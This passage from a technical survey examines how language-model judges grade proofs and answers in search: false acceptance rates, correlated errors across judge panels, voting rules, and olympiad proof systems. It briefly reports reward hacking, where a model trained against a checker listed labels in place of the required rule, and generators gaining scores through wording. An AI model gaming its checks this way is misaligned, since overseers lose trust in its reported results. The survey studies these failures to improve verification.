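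All eight proofs relied on at least one unsupported claim. An automatic filter searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and passed the sentences containing them to a judge. The judge correctly confirmed five unsupported claims in four of the proofs. In the other four, the key claims had no such phrases around them, so the filter missed them and the judge never saw them. Eight proofs by an older model are too few to estimate a general rate.

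*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured false acceptances on a much larger scale. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university problems in ten areas of mathematics, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Seven other judges, each a model with a marking scheme, then marked the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows for a small oversight but not an error. The table shows three of the judges. The values of *t* for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are derived from the published pass rates.

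| Judge | *t* | *f* | Ceiling at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

One accepted proof concerned the dual of a plane graph, a second graph with a vertex for each region of the first. The argument is valid only if the original graph is connected, but the proof omitted that assumption. The expert gave the proof 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 and praised the construction as sound.

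The judges might have done better if they had reasoned first. The prompt asked for the score before the justification, so a model without hidden reasoning had to grade the proof before writing any reasoning. Some of the false acceptances are also near misses, in which the expert gave 0.75 and the judge 0.9. However, a simple pass-or-fail prompt produced the same leniency, and when the judges wrote critiques, they often described a serious flaw and still gave a generous score.

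Whether the judges scored too high or too low depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores averaged about 0.15 below the experts', because the models marked answers down for omitting routine steps and the experts did not. An error rate averaged over all of mathematics would poorly predict the errors in either subject.

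### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The flawed proof about *n*² − 1, used earlier to explain scoring, reaches a true conclusion. Accepting the proof does no harm if the user wants only the conclusion, but it counts as a false acceptance if the user wants a proof.

Most tests cannot measure this error, because they label a solution by its final answer. Zhou and colleagues also did this, so their true accept rates include some solutions with faulty reasoning. The problem is worst for multiple-choice questions. If a model can work out 40% of a set of three-option questions and guesses the rest, a third of its correct answers are guesses, compared with about 13% if the questions have ten options.

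Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of how often a model exploited a checking program, rather than a judge. In one logic benchmark, a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the program tests only whether the rule gives the right labels. After training against the program, one model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A judge might notice the missing rule if it read the response, but would not if it mainly compared the final labels.

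### Style and length

Dense notation can make a proof look rigorous. Gonzalez and colleagues correlated the scores with the amount of LaTeX (the standard code for typesetting mathematics) in each proof. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.04 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores. Notation probably did sway the two weaker judges a little, because GPT-5.2 Pro agreed more closely with the experts and showed no such correlation on the same proofs. If the correlation arose only because better proofs use more notation, GPT-5.2 Pro would probably have shown it too. The team also looked at length but gives figures only for notation.

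Gupta and Joshi report a larger effect for a process reward model. A generator trained against this model scored steadily higher, but 43% of the gain came from wording and disappeared when they rephrased its responses. They also report that judges sometimes accept nearly empty responses.

Style is sometimes evidence of correctness. When Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow conventions for naming, comments and line length, wrong programs that passed the basic tests followed them less often than correct programs did, so a judge could have used tidiness as some evidence that a program was correct. Tidiness would no longer help if a generator learned to write tidy code whether or not it worked.

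### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge's general leniency can affect its scores more than any preference for answers from its own model family. Gonzalez and colleagues used a regression to predict a judge's score from the expert's score, the judge's general strictness, and whether judge and generator came from the same family. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharing a family changed the score by +0.033 for Gemini, −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT and −0.014 for DeepSeek. Llama 4 Maverick's general leniency raised its average score by 0.106, three times the largest of these effects.

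Other evidence suggests that self-preference has a small effect in mathematics. *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of whether models will "prove" false statements, used GPT-5-mini as its judge. Replacing this judge with Grok-4-Fast, from another company, left the models' scores almost unchanged. When MathArena marked the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded Claude Opus 4.6's solutions more generously than its own.

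A judge can still be a poor choice for scoring answers from its own model family because it may make the same errors as the generator. This problem is separate from a bias toward familiar style, so rewording the answers would not fix it.

### Order effects in pairs

Judges that compare two candidates tend to favour one position, and the cost depends on how the comparisons are scored. Suppose a judge always picks the first candidate in a share *b* of pairs, and otherwise picks the better one with probability *a*. If the order is random, its accuracy is

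(1 − *b*)*a* + *b*/2

If candidate order decides a judge's verdict on a fraction *b* of pairs, and the judge is right on a fraction *a* of the rest, giving the same verdict in both orders, then it picks the better candidate in both orders on (1 − *b*)*a* of all pairs. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, its accuracy is 72% by this measure and 82% when each order is scored separately. Doubling the difference gives *b*.

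Researchers usually remove the effect of answer order instead of reporting its size, so it is hard to give a reliable rate for mathematics or knowledge questions. JudgeBench's score, for example, combines order effects with ordinary inconsistency. Randomising the order stops a search from systematically favouring one candidate, but chance still decides the affected comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders shows which comparisons are affected.

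### False premises

A judge may also fail to notice that the question itself is wrong. One algebra problem in QEDBench asked for a proof of a statement that turned out to be false. Some models "proved" it by claiming that *K*[*x*, *y*], the ring of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain, which means that every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. The polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that is a counterexample, because it contains both *x* and *y*, which have no common factor except constants. The experts gave these proofs 0. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, nearly every leading judge gave them 0.9, which is a pass.

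In a problem on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the smallest total edge weight, a judge instead failed a solver who was right. The problem asked for a proof that the tree is unique if and only if two properties hold. One of the properties isn't necessary, and the solver said so and gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the mathematics but marked the solver down to 0.75, a fail, for not proving the statement as set. Gemini 3.0 Pro called the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but gave 0.9 rather than full marks.

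The marking schemes may have contributed to these errors. The judges were prompted to grade only by the scheme, and a scheme for proving a statement is written on the assumption that the statement is true. These are also selected cases, so they don't show how often judges overlook a false premise. That rate is hard to measure even with a test designed for it. After *BrokenMath* was released, three of its supposedly false statements turned out to be true or impossible to disprove.

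A large search makes this error more likely to reach the user. If a statement is false, every proof of it that the judge accepts is wrong. If the judge has a false accept rate of *f*, the probability that it accepts at least one of *N* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* = 5%, a search over 64 attempts returns a "proof" of the false statement 96% of the time.

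## Does judging more often, or with more judges, help?

Extra verdicts on a candidate answer help only if they are wrong in different cases. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote usually gains much less than it would if their errors were independent, and sometimes lowers the precision ceiling. Requiring every judge to accept an answer can remove far more false acceptances than a majority vote, but it also rejects many correct answers.

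### The jury argument

The argument for using several judges goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

Suppose several judges each have the error rates of the running example (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1), err independently, and accept a candidate by majority vote.

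| Judges | True accept rate | False accept rate | Ceiling at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.028 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.996 |

By this calculation, nine mediocre judges would almost remove the limit on search, assuming that a wrong answer accepted by one judge is no more likely than any other wrong answer to be accepted by the next. But several models are probably prone to the same plausible mistake, such as inferring that a number is divisible by 8 because it is divisible by 4 and by 2.

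A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this costs. Give each judge an error score of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *v* be the variance of that score. If every pair of judges has error correlation *r*, the average score of *k* judges has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. An average over *n* independent judges would have variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

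*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This equals *k* when *r* = 0, and it equals 1 when *r* = 1. For values of *r* in between, it cannot exceed 1/*r*, no matter how many judges are added.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven families. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This is some way from grading a proof, but it has unusually good labels. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

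9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The first five judges already supplied about 90% of that, and no panel with this correlation could exceed 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

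The comparison with the best judge is a little harsh on the panel, because Kohli used the correct labels to identify that judge. The average judge scored 67.5%, so the panel would still help someone who didn't know which model to trust. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, though the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

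Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, which is closer to the judging that search needs. The panel had 2.0 effective votes there and scored 92.7%, while the best judge scored 95.5%.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of what was lost because the judges were not independent. The exception was an unstable method that recovered more on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

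A panel can be better than its best member even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, yet no single judge did better than the panel. Changing the model helped more than rewording the question: three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%.

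However, the study somewhat favours the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted a product's original label without human review whenever the panel agreed with it. This happened in 89% of cases. A single judge that correctly disagreed with such a label would have been marked wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12.

### When a majority vote lowers the ceiling

For search, the important question is how voting changes each of the two error rates. Let *T*_k and *F*_k be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that a majority of *k* calls accepts. The precision ceiling depends on their ratio, so, as Iyengar proves, taking *k* calls instead of one lowers the ceiling exactly when

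*F*_k / *F*₁ > *T*_k / *T*₁

Voting does harm only when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

A majority vote over many judge calls accepts nearly every candidate that a single call would accept more than half the time, and rejects nearly all others. The vote is therefore almost certain to accept a wrong answer that a single call would accept 75% of the time.

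Iyengar gives two examples with *p* = 0.4. In both, 60% of the wrong candidates have *q* = 0.75 and the rest have *q* = 0.05. In case A, 90% of the correct candidates have *q* = 1 and the other 10% have *q* = 0. In case B, every correct candidate has *q* = 0.6.

| Calls | Ceiling, case A | Ceiling, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.53 |

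In case A, voting can't improve the true accept rate, so it only adds false acceptances. In case B, voting eventually helps because it turns weak support for correct answers into acceptance, but nine calls are far too few to show the benefit.

Real judges gave mixed results. Iyengar sent each call to a random member of a panel of eight language models and compared a single call with the majority vote of nine calls. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made errors independently at the same average rate, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have fooled that many.

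| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions whose ceiling fell | 61% | 14% or fewer |
| Average ceiling, one call | 0.717 | 0.569 |
| Average ceiling, nine calls | 0.718 | 0.638 |

The success rate on MATH-500 changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA's science questions, it rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grew with the number of candidates because a larger search depends more on precision.

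The judges' average error rates alone would have predicted gains on GPQA of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the actual gains. Averaging hides how the error rates varied with question difficulty, so a pilot on a few dozen labelled questions would need to record the verdicts for each question separately.

Calling one judge repeatedly averages out its random errors but doesn't remove the errors it makes every time. This may be why voting helped the specially trained AIME judge described earlier but didn't stop GPT-5 from accepting wrong olympiad proofs.

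### Requiring every verdict to be favourable

A majority vote also discards information. In case A, it accepts both the correct candidates that every call accepts and the wrong ones that three-quarters of calls accept, although the two are easy to tell apart. Under a unanimity rule, a candidate passes *k* calls with probability *q*^*k*. With 16 calls, the ceiling in case A rises from 0.56 to 0.99. In case B it falls from 0.46 to 0.03, because the wrong candidates there are more convincing to the judge. Unanimity works when correct candidates are more likely than wrong ones to be accepted by nearly every call. Best-of-*N* needs much the same condition at the top of its scale.

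Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that proofs usually meet this condition, because a judge can easily miss an error, but a capable judge that reports one normally has a reason. Their method therefore rejects a proof if any of several checks finds a flaw. If one reading catches a particular error 20% of the time, twelve readings catch it 93% of the time. But a judge that wrongly objects to a correct proof in 2% of readings will reject 22% of correct proofs over twelve readings.

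The simplest version reads the whole proof several times. Another splits the proof into short passages and checks each one closely. The progressive version combines them:

1. Check the whole proof, and reject it if the judge finds an error.
2. Split a surviving proof in half and check each half.
3. Keep halving and checking until the passages reach a minimum length or the rounds run out.

With *n* rounds this takes at most 2^*n* − 1 checks, and bad proofs often drop out after the first.

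On IMO-GradingBench, three progressive rounds with GPT-5-mini lowered the true accept rate from 0.917 to 0.850 and the false accept rate from about 0.34 to 0.18. These changes would raise the ceiling at *p* = 0.2 from 0.40 to 0.54. Majority voting over repeated readings made almost no difference on a subset of the same benchmark.

Strict judging may reject fewer correct proofs than these figures suggest, at least with a good judge. The team reread some of the proofs that human markers had passed but the progressive method had rejected.

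| Judge | Proofs reread | Objection was wrong | Minor error found | Serious error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

In half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections, the model had found a real error that the markers missed. The small Qwen model mostly rejected sound proofs for bad reasons, so a pessimistic rule suits it poorly. The samples are small, and the reviewers were judging their own method.

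Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) until they passed. It scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with 12 readings of the whole proof, and 22 with the progressive method, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 readings. Four of the five points separating the two checking methods came from one problem, so this is weak evidence that the progressive method scores higher.

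### The Nemotron audit

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, NVIDIA, September 2026) shows how much the exact threshold for accepting a proof can matter. It describes a proof search built around three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. Two of them, one fine-tuned on worked examples and one trained by reinforcement learning, acted as judges. Each read every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if it got full marks in all 16 readings.

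The team then audited 300 proofs, the 25 that the panel had accepted and 275 others with a range of scores. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which were correct. The last two columns below apply the audit's error rates to a question with *p* = 0.2.

| Rule | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Ceiling | Candidates per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 readings | 18.7% | 1.1% | 0.81 | 22 |
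| At least 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 0.37 | 5 |
| At least 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 0.40 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned judge alone, all 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 0.63 | 10 |

Allowing two dissenting readings let in about 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones. The strict rule rejected about 100 of the 123 correct proofs, and at 22 candidates per acceptance it would need about 350 readings to accept one. Moshkov and colleagues think this tradeoff is worthwhile in their system. A false acceptance ends the search, while a correct proof that narrowly fails stays in the pool, where the search can revise it or submit it if nothing better appears. Rejecting 81% of correct proofs would be much more damaging in a search with only a few candidates and no revision.

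The second judge helped because it made different mistakes. On its own, the fine-tuned judge accepted eight wrong proofs. The judge trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of them, while the original Nemotron model would have rejected only two. Adding the original model as a third judge removed two correct proofs and no wrong ones, since a lenient judge seldom rejects a proof that two strict judges have accepted.

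Two of the 25 accepted proofs did not meet the jury's standard. One had a trivial gap, but the other relied on a false symmetry argument and reached a wrong answer. Each of the three Nemotron models read both proofs eight times and gave them full marks every time, so no rule based on those 24 readings could have rejected these two proofs without also rejecting a correct one.

The 1.1% is uncertain because it is based on two proofs, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.7%. The audit also deliberately included many high-scoring proofs, so it is better for comparing rules than for estimating error rates in ordinary use. The jury is also a panel of language models. At the 2026 IMO, both the jury and the Nemotron judges gave two of the system's proofs more credit than the official markers did. Any wrong proof that both accepted would count here as a correct acceptance.

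### Dividing a budget between candidates and judging

Every extra reading uses computation that could have produced another candidate. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made this trade explicit for a model that judges its own solutions. With *S* solutions, *V* judgments of each, and judgments *λ* times as long as solutions, the cost is proportional to

*C* = *S*(1 + *λV*)

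Judging looked better than taking the most common answer (*V* = 0) when both used the same number of solutions, but usually looked worse when both used the same amount of computation. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a trained judge needed 8 times the computation to match the most common answer and 128 times to beat it by 3.8%. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME problems, judging needed 4 times the computation to match it and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%.

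Judging was more worthwhile on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. On the hardest level of MATH, it improved results by up to 30% in relative terms. An untrained judge needed up to 16 times as much computation as a trained one to get the same result. The comparison with voting applies only to short answers, because two proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word, so voting doesn't work on them.

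Singhi and colleagues then found the best split at each budget and fitted

*S* ∝ *C*^0.57 and *V* ∝ *C*^0.39

A hundredfold increase in computation should therefore go toward about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many judgments of each. The exponents come from one small model on one test set, but the team found that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of judgments with other models too.

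Iyengar tested an adapted version of this rule against SPLIT, the planner described earlier that chooses the split from a labelled pilot. The table gives each method's regret, meaning how many percentage points it fell below the best split in hindsight. One judge call used as much of the budget as one candidate.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent judge calls | 0.23 | 0.53 |
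| Adapted rule of Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Always using nine calls did worst on both sets, even though nine calls improved precision on GPQA. A budget of 64 units allows 32 candidates with one call each, but only 6 with nine. The adapted rule was best by a small margin on MATH-500 but clearly worse than SPLIT on GPQA, so a pilot is most useful when nobody knows whether extra judging helps on that kind of question.

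Rejection sampling also saves computation because it stops at the first acceptance. In simulations on programming problems with unit tests, stopping there used 5% to 25% less of the budget than a fixed plan, with about the same success. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems, and choosing the next problem and generator as results came in, raised success by an average of 0.56 points.

### Weighting weak judges

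If judges vote equally, several poor ones can outvote a good one. Weaver, introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, weights 33 language-model judges and reward models by their estimated error rates. It converts their scores to accept-or-reject votes and drops the least informative judges. The remaining difficulty is estimating *t* and *f* for each judge with almost no labelled answers.

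The solution uses how often judges agree. If judges *i* and *j* err independently,

P(*i* accepts) = *pt*_i + (1 − *p*)*f*_i

P(both accept) = *pt*_i*t*_j + (1 − *p*)*f*_i*f*_j

The left-hand sides can be counted from unlabelled answers, and *p* can be estimated by labelling 1% of the questions. With 33 judges there are 66 unknown rates and 561 equations, so a program can search for the rates that fit the equations best. It then scores each candidate answer by starting with the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) and multiplying by *t*/*f* for every judge that accepts the answer and by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*) for every judge that rejects it.

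Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four mathematics, science and general-knowledge sets. These are the average success rates.

| Way of choosing | Success |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

The unweighted average gained almost nothing over the first answer, so the weights and the wider choice of judges evidently mattered a lot. Adding judges in order of accuracy improved on the best single judge by up to 8.5%, but each added judge helped less than the one before. The paper attributes these shrinking gains to biases that the judges share on hard questions.

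The method's equations assume that those shared biases don't exist. When several judges make the same mistake, Weaver treats their votes as independent evidence, so its confidence is too high. This may partly explain why the released Weaver scores did so poorly in Iyengar's GPQA test, described earlier, although the Weaver paper reports 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of hard GPQA questions. An optional step in Weaver groups questions by the measured ratio of correct to wrong answers, which nobody would know for open questions.

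Running 33 judges on every candidate takes far more computation than writing the candidates. The researchers therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut judging computation by 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of the questions in each test set and evaluated it on the rest, so a user with a new kind of question would first have to run the full panel to produce training data.

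## How much has judge-guided search gained in practice?

Judge-guided search has often achieved about half the improvement that always picking the best of the same candidates would have. Systems that also revise their candidates have reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Experts have accepted from zero to nine of a system's proofs on sets of ten research problems.

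Comparing systems fairly takes four numbers: success with a single attempt, coverage, success after selection, and the computation spent. Three of them combine into one measure:

share of possible gain = (success after selection − success with one attempt) / (coverage − success with one attempt)

A random choice scores about 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Coverage is hard to measure for proofs because someone has to grade every candidate proof, so the comparison works best for short answers.

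### Sampling and self-checking

A larger experiment by Zhao and colleagues included the AIME problem that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly once in 200 attempts. The model wrote 200 solutions to each question and judged each one up to 50 times. In each judgment, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas, then looked for errors. When the three best solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

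The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a benchmark that includes mathematics and logic puzzles.

| Test | One attempt | Most common answer | Judge's choice | Coverage | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 70% |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 59% |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 52% |
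| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 46% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and 15 AIME questions are too few to estimate a percentage precisely. But the judge did better on all four tests than taking the most common answer did. On MATH it needed the pairwise comparisons, because without them it chose 457 correct answers, three fewer than taking the most common answer did.

The judging was expensive. For an AIME question, 200 solutions with 50 judgments each took about 130 million tokens, or roughly $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak solutions after ten judgments would cut that to about $200. Taking the most common answer needs no judging, but extra samples don't improve it much. With 1,000 samples instead of 200, it got one fewer AIME question and two fewer reasoning questions right.

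Zhao and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, judge Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions, which cut the cost to about $12 per question. The share of possible gain fell to 60% on AIME, 43% on MATH, 25% on LiveBench mathematics and 28% on LiveBench reasoning. Since Pro wrote the solutions in both cases, nearly all of the drop must come from the judge. On MATH, Flash's choices were worse than picking the most common answer.

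On questions with at least one correct candidate, the judge chose correctly more often as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could score highly. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct solution written clearly enough to pass almost every check.

That matches the theory of best-of-*N*, in which only the top of the judge's scale matters for a large search. When the team converted this judge's scores into accept-or-reject verdicts on a sample of older AIME problems, it accepted about 93% of correct solutions and 7% of wrong ones. If one solution in 200 were correct, choosing at random among those accepted would succeed only 6% of the time. In the AIME example, the judge found the one correct solution because it gave that solution a score of 98%, well above the highest-scoring wrong one.

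### How good a judge does tree search need?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, asked how accurate a judge has to be before a more elaborate search beats best-of-*N*. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs that solve school mathematics problems. They compared three methods:

- Re-ranking is best-of-*N* with five programs.
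- Revision rewrites the best program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search extends the best partial program by one line or clause, completes it in several ways, and gives the new step the highest score among the completions.

To control the judge's accuracy, the experiment simulated one with a program that scored each candidate using the known answer, then reversed the score with a chosen probability. When the judge was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking and revision. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform both. Revision was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until the judge was perfect.

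The next table compares real judges with a perfect one. On Spider, a set of database questions, GPT-3.5 also received what each query returned.

| Test and judge | Re-ranking | Revision | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 47.0% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K, perfect judge | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Spider, GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Spider, perfect judge | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

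None of the differences between methods on GSM8K was statistically significant, partly because tree search was so slow that the team ran it on only 100 problems. On a harder set of database questions, tree search with GPT-3.5 took 405 seconds per question, compared with 24 seconds for re-ranking.

Revision often failed by discarding a correct answer. With the best judge on Spider, re-ranking got 37 questions right that revision got wrong. In 15 of them, revision had already written a correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. A search can avoid losing the correct version by keeping every candidate until the end.

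The 90% threshold is specific to an experiment with one weak generator, five candidates per question, and simulated errors that fell at random, whereas real judges tend to repeat the same errors. GPT-4-Turbo was the only judge above the threshold, picking the correct program in 93.8% of GSM8K pairs, but the team left it out of the full tree searches because of its cost.

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best when final answers can be checked reliably. It reports typical gains of 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming, but these are gains over a single answer, so they don't show that tree search beats best-of-*N* with the same computation. The coverage losses that Yu and colleagues measured in beam search suggest that tree search often won't do so when the judge is noisy.

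Wei and colleagues also describe searches in which every node is a complete solution and every branch is a revision, so the judge never has to predict whether a partial argument will succeed. Recent systems for olympiad proofs search in roughly this way.

### Generate, judge and revise

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a search in which one model, trained for both roles, writes the proofs and judges them:

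1. The model writes 64 proofs and judges each one 64 times. Each judgment lists any errors and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The search takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores. It pairs each with eight of its judgments, chosen at random but with priority for those that report an error.
3. For each of the 512 pairs, the model writes a revised proof.
4. The model judges the revised proofs, and they join the pool.
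5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 judgments.

Experts marked the final proofs and found five of the six IMO 2025 problems fully solved. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, the system scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. It did less well on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with 73.8% of the points.

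According to Shao and colleagues, the model's proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 judgments, and on the other problems it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. False acceptances therefore don't seem to have hurt its results much, and it mostly failed on problems where it hadn't found a correct proof.

The contest scores don't show how much the search contributed, because there is no single-attempt score to compare them with. A smaller experiment on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO gives a better indication. The team ran 32 independent attempts at each problem and allowed each attempt up to seven revisions. The average score rose substantially with more revisions, and the proofs that the model itself rated highest scored better than the average. But these scores came from the project's own judge, which the generator had trained against, so some of the improvement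 could reflect proofs better suited to that judge rather than better mathematics.

### Two later designs

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a much smaller search built around the model MiniMax-M3. The search starts with 32 proofs, judges each four times and keeps each proof's lowest score. In each round it picks four promising proofs with different openings and revises each in two ways. A "patch" fixes the errors that the judge reported, while a "rewrite" tries a different route. Both also use short summaries of the other attempts.

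The search stops early only when two proofs have perfect scores, because a single perfect score may be a false acceptance. The four highest-scoring proofs then go into a knockout, with three votes per match. *MaxProof*, a company blog post from MiniMax, attributes some of the largest gains to one rule in the judge's prompt, which requires the judge to separate what the proof contains from what the judge has worked out itself, so that it doesn't fill the gaps in an incomplete proof.

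Moshkov and colleagues' Nemotron system falls between the other two in size. Its three models write 384 proofs in the first round, using eight prompts that call for different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for a counterexample. Later rounds revise up to 16 of the best proofs, using up to eight critiques of each. At the end, all three models grade each finalist 16 times, giving a mark out of seven each time, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

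The next table compares the three designs. Its totals are upper limits per problem, assuming that every revised proof gets as many judgments as an original one.

| | DeepSeekMath-V2 | MaxProof | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round proofs | 64 | 32 | 384 |
| Judgments per proof | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Revised proofs per round | 512 | 8 | 192 |
| Rounds of revision | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Total proofs | 8,256 | 112 | 1,728 |
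| Total judgments in the search | 528,384 | 448 | 27,648 |
| Contest | IMO 2025 | IMO 2025 | IMO 2026 |
| Score out of 42 | 35 | 35 | 30 |

MaxProof matched DeepSeekMath-V2 on the same contest with a search that could be over 1,000 times smaller. But it used a newer model, and the judge prompt printed in its paper includes a reference solution. If the contest runs used that prompt as printed, the score overstates what the method could do on an open problem. Neither system solved the sixth problem of IMO 2025. None of MaxProof's candidates for that problem earned any points, so better judging could not have helped.

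Nemotron officially took part in IMO 2026 and finished one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It received full marks on four problems, and its judges had accepted proofs for exactly those four. For each of the other two, it submitted the best proof it had and received one point. The judges therefore made no false acceptances, but four proofs are far too few to establish an error rate.

Most of the computation in that run earned no points. The six submitted proofs took about 707 million tokens, and the four correct ones were ready within 76 minutes. Finishing the rounds in progress and continuing on the two unsolved problems used another 1.6 billion tokens. After the contest, the team continued the search on the sixth problem. It found a better proof in the eighth round, after nearly eight and a half hours, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

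### Gains from selection and gains from revision

MaxProof's records make it possible to separate the two, because they include the best score in the pool after every round.

| Points out of 42 | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the first 32 proofs | 24 | 36 |
| Best proof after revision | 35 | 40 |
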